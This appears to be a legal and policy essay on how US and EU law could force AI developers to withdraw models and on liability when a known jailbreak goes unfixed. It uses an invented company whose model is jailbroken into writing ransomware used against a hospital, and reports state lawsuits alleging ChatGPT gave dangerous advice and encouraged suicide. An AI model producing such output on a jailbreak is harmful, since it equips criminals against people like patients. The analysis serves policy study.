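Both powers work best against a company that hosts its own model and does business where the order applies. Neither condition holds in the United States for Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3. American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and a Biden-era rule on exporting weights, which the Trump administration abandoned, exempted openly published models (Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). Even without these exemptions, an export ban would achieve little against a model that a Chinese company had already put online.

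The AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, so the Commission could ask Z.AI to withdraw GLM-5.3. Z.AI could take down its download page and close its paid service in Europe. A recall would require much more, because the Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Z.AI cannot do any of this to weights on other people's machines, and could only ask them to delete their copies. If Z.AI ignored the Commission's request, the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with few assets in Europe.

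| | US "is informed" letter | Article 93 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the item, or interim control of an emerging technology | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Speed | Immediate | No fixed timetable, usually after discussions |
| Domestic hosted model | Can force a shutdown, though no court has confirmed this | Can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |
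| Weights already downloaded | Exception for widely disseminated software | Can end further distribution by the developer |
| Foreign developer | Little hold without a link to the United States | Applies if the model is on the EU market, but fines may be hard to collect |

Governments have more influence over intermediaries, such as the companies that host downloads or rent out computers. Article 93 applies to model developers, so European officials would have to use another law to order a hosting platform to act, or persuade it to do so voluntarily. In the United States, BIS introduced a licence requirement in November for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The requirement could make it harder for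 some companies to run or train large models, but it applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous.

An order against a hosted model can also be pointless if an unrestricted model offers the same help. The members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him, and whether Commerce had tested them all by the same standard. Officials should answer both questions before they issue an order, or within days of issuing it if they cannot wait. Chatham House adds that excluding foreigners also shuts out allied governments' testing institutes, which could have helped answer them.

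### When a delay counts as negligence

Liability works more slowly than an order, because a court decides who pays only after someone has been harmed. But the prospect of paying can give a developer a reason to act early, even in countries where no official has the power to intervene.

Suppose the fictional company Northlake hosts a model and confirms on 1 April that a jailbreak gets the model to write working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Engineers could block the jailbreak by 6 April, but managers postpone the change until 1 May because it might disrupt a product launch. On 20 April, a criminal uses the jailbreak to shut down a hospital's computers. This delays a patient's treatment and causes a lasting injury, and the patient sues Northlake.

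In the United States, the patient could sue Northlake for negligence. The patient would generally have to show that Northlake owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the injury. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime. They are more willing if the crime was foreseeable, and Northlake had a report that described almost exactly what happened.

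A court might decide whether the delay was unreasonable by using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant is careless if the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If blocking the jailbreak would have cost Northlake's customers $100,000 a day in lost work, the 25 days from 6 April to 1 May would have cost $2.5 million. If there was a 5% chance of an attack in that time, with average damage of $100 million, the expected harm was $5 million. On these invented figures, Northlake should have blocked the jailbreak. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides would argue about the same quantities.

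Northlake would not gain much by pointing out that security researchers often allow a vendor 45 or 90 days. Those deadlines limit how long the finder of a flaw keeps quiet, and they do not entitle a company to leave its own service exposed once a fix is ready.

The patient would probably find causation the hardest thing to prove. If the criminal had obtained the ransomware on 3 April, even a prompt fix would have come too late. Northlake could also argue that the criminal would have got the same code from a weaker public model. The tests that developers use to grade a jailbreak could therefore become evidence in court, as could the request logs showing when the criminal used the jailbreak.

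### Product defects and duties after a sale

A claim for a defective product focuses on the product, not the company's conduct. American states have their own rules, but many courts consult the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The *Restatement* is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under its test for design defects, the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A model with a better classifier might count as a reasonable alternative.

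Under the *Restatement*, courts judge a design as of the time of sale. If Northlake released its model in January, what it learned in April could not make that design defective. The patient could reply that Northlake hosts the model and so supplied it again on 20 April, when it knew about the flaw. It is unclear whether courts would accept this. Courts also disagree on whether software is a product. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed, but not claims over the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective.

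Section 10 of the *Restatement* deals with dangers that come to light after a sale. A seller can be liable for failing to warn if a reasonable seller would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

- the seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- the people who need the warning can be identified and are probably unaware of the risk;
- the warning can reach them and they can act on it;
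- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Northlake clearly meets the first condition, and it could easily have emailed its business customers. But that warning would have done little for the patient if the criminal was one of those customers. It would have helped if the criminal had reached the model through a customer's chatbot, because that customer could have switched off the feature the criminal used. Northlake could also have warned hospitals, but they were not its customers, and a court might doubt whether they could have done much with three weeks' notice.

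If people had downloaded the model, a court could decide that Northlake had no way to identify anyone to warn, or that posting a notice on the download page was an easy and obvious step. A developer that collects contact details from willing users can warn them more easily, but it also has less excuse for not doing so.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. No official had ordered Northlake to withdraw its model, so this section would not help the patient. If Northlake had announced a withdrawal but forgotten a copy running on a partner's cloud, it could have been liable for harm from that copy.

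This rule makes sense for cars, where a recall is expensive and the owner already has the vehicle. It suits hosted models poorly, because Northlake could have stopped the harmful service in minutes. An ordinary negligence claim fits the facts better, because the patient complains that Northlake kept running a service it knew to be dangerous, and Northlake had more control over that service than a manufacturer has over goods it sold years ago.

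### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used through the cloud. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

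The directive also makes manufacturers responsible for longer. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It can no longer do so if the product is still within its control and the defect results from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. Control includes the ability to supply updates, which Northlake can certainly do for a model on its own machines.

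If the injury had happened in a European hospital in April 2027, and Northlake had released the model after the new rules began to apply, the patient would have a much stronger case than in the United States. Northlake could not reduce its liability because a criminal had also contributed to the harm. A court could order it to disclose relevant evidence, such as its record of the jailbreak report, and presume that the model was defective if Northlake refused. Manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but if the product stays under their control, they must show that this was true for the whole period of control. Northlake knew of the flaw from 1 April, so this defence would fail.

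Liability remains uncertain because the test is whether the product offers the safety people are entitled to expect, and a court might decide that nobody can expect a model to resist every jailbreak. Northlake would find this harder to argue after leaving a known jailbreak unfixed for a month. The directive compensates only individuals, for injury and for damage to private property or data, so the hospital would have to recover its own losses under national law or a contract.

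The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the student's model into a commercial product can be liable for it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. If a court considered that release commercial, the company could be liable for failing to offer a corrected version. It would not be liable if users were offered the correction and did not install it.

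All of this depends on national law, because a directive does not normally create duties between private parties by itself. Each member state has to adopt its own legislation by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person might be left with the older and weaker rules. The release date also matters, because models already on the market before the deadline generally stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them.

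The table applies each legal ground to the case of the 30-day delay.

| Ground | Model hosted by Northlake | Weights downloaded before the flaw was known |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | Strong if the fix was ready and would have prevented the attack | Weaker, since Northlake could only warn people and publish a fix |
| Design defect (US) | Unclear whether a hosted model is a product and when Northlake supplied it | Depends on which risks were foreseeable at release |
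| Duty to warn, section 10 | Customers are easy to reach, but a warning does not stop a criminal customer | Holders are mostly unknown; a public notice is possible |
| Duty to recall, section 11 | Only after a specific order or a careless voluntary recall | The same, and nobody could retrieve the copies |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Likely to cover a missing safety update | Exempt if non-commercial open source; otherwise Northlake may have to offer an update |

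### What the 2026 lawsuits may decide

Two suits that American states brought against OpenAI in autumn 2026 may show how courts treat a developer's conduct, but neither closely resembles the case of the 30-day delay. California sued on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model at the time, so the case is mainly about how a company tests its models. It could still influence later cases about released models if the court explains what a developer should foresee.

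Eight other states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting the product as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

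These are allegations that courts will need time to test. The most useful evidence about OpenAI's conduct after release would be internal records of when it learned of each problem and what it did next. The states' case would be much stronger if the company kept describing the product as safe after its own staff had reported otherwise. But the dispute is partly about what OpenAI told the public, so the states could win without establishing how quickly a developer has to repair a model.

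### Whether liability discourages companies from recording flaws

Records like these can help an injured person prove negligence, so companies may have a reason not to create them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks for this reason. On this view, a company reduces its legal risk by not answering a report of a jailbreak, because an answer would prove that it knew about the problem.

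Ignoring reports is a poor legal strategy, even though the incentive to do so is real. Section 10 covers risks that a seller reasonably should know about, as well as those it does know about. Even the automatic reply that xAI sent Barton-Cooper is evidence that the company received the jailbreak report. If someone later used that jailbreak to hurt people, a jury might judge a company that never read the report more harshly than one that tried to fix the problem and failed. There is also little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits explains the silence, and understaffed or disorganised teams would also leave reports unanswered.

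In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product was defective. If Northlake installed a better classifier after the attack, the patient's lawyers generally could not present it as an admission of fault. But the rule does not cover the report of 1 April or the emails in which managers decided to wait, and a company worried about liability would prefer not to have such records.

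A legislature could extend the protection through a safe harbour for developers. Aviation offers a partial model, in which pilots can report unintentional violations in confidence to a programme run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the regulator generally does not penalise them. A similar rule for AI might spare developers fines and punitive damages if they confirmed a serious jailbreak within a week and promptly began to restrict or repair the model. Injured people should still be able to claim compensation, since otherwise they would be paying for the developer's incentive to behave well.

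Legislators could also require developers to keep records, so that a developer could not protect itself by having none. It might have to log the date of each serious report, the grade it assigned, who made the decision and when the fix went live. If the log was missing, a court could presume that the developer had known about the flaw, much as the European directive presumes a defect when a company withholds evidence. The log would cost far less than a classifier. It would work best with a safe harbour, because a duty to keep records does not by itself give anyone a reason to investigate a report thoroughly.

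The Illinois bill SB 3444 would limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in support of it in April 2026. Anthropic lobbied against it from the start, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI later backed away from the bill after public criticism. OpenAI's testimony is good evidence that the company worries about liability, but not that this worry makes it ignore reports.

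There are reasonable arguments for a high cap on liability or for compulsory insurance. Damages from a single catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and a larger bill is no further deterrent to a company already facing bankruptcy. Insurers may also refuse to cover a risk without a ceiling. But exempting developers entirely from paying for mass harm would give them less reason to spend money on preventing the worst outcomes, and would have made it even easier for Northlake's managers to put the product launch first. Any limit should at least not protect companies that knew about a serious hazard and could have stopped it.
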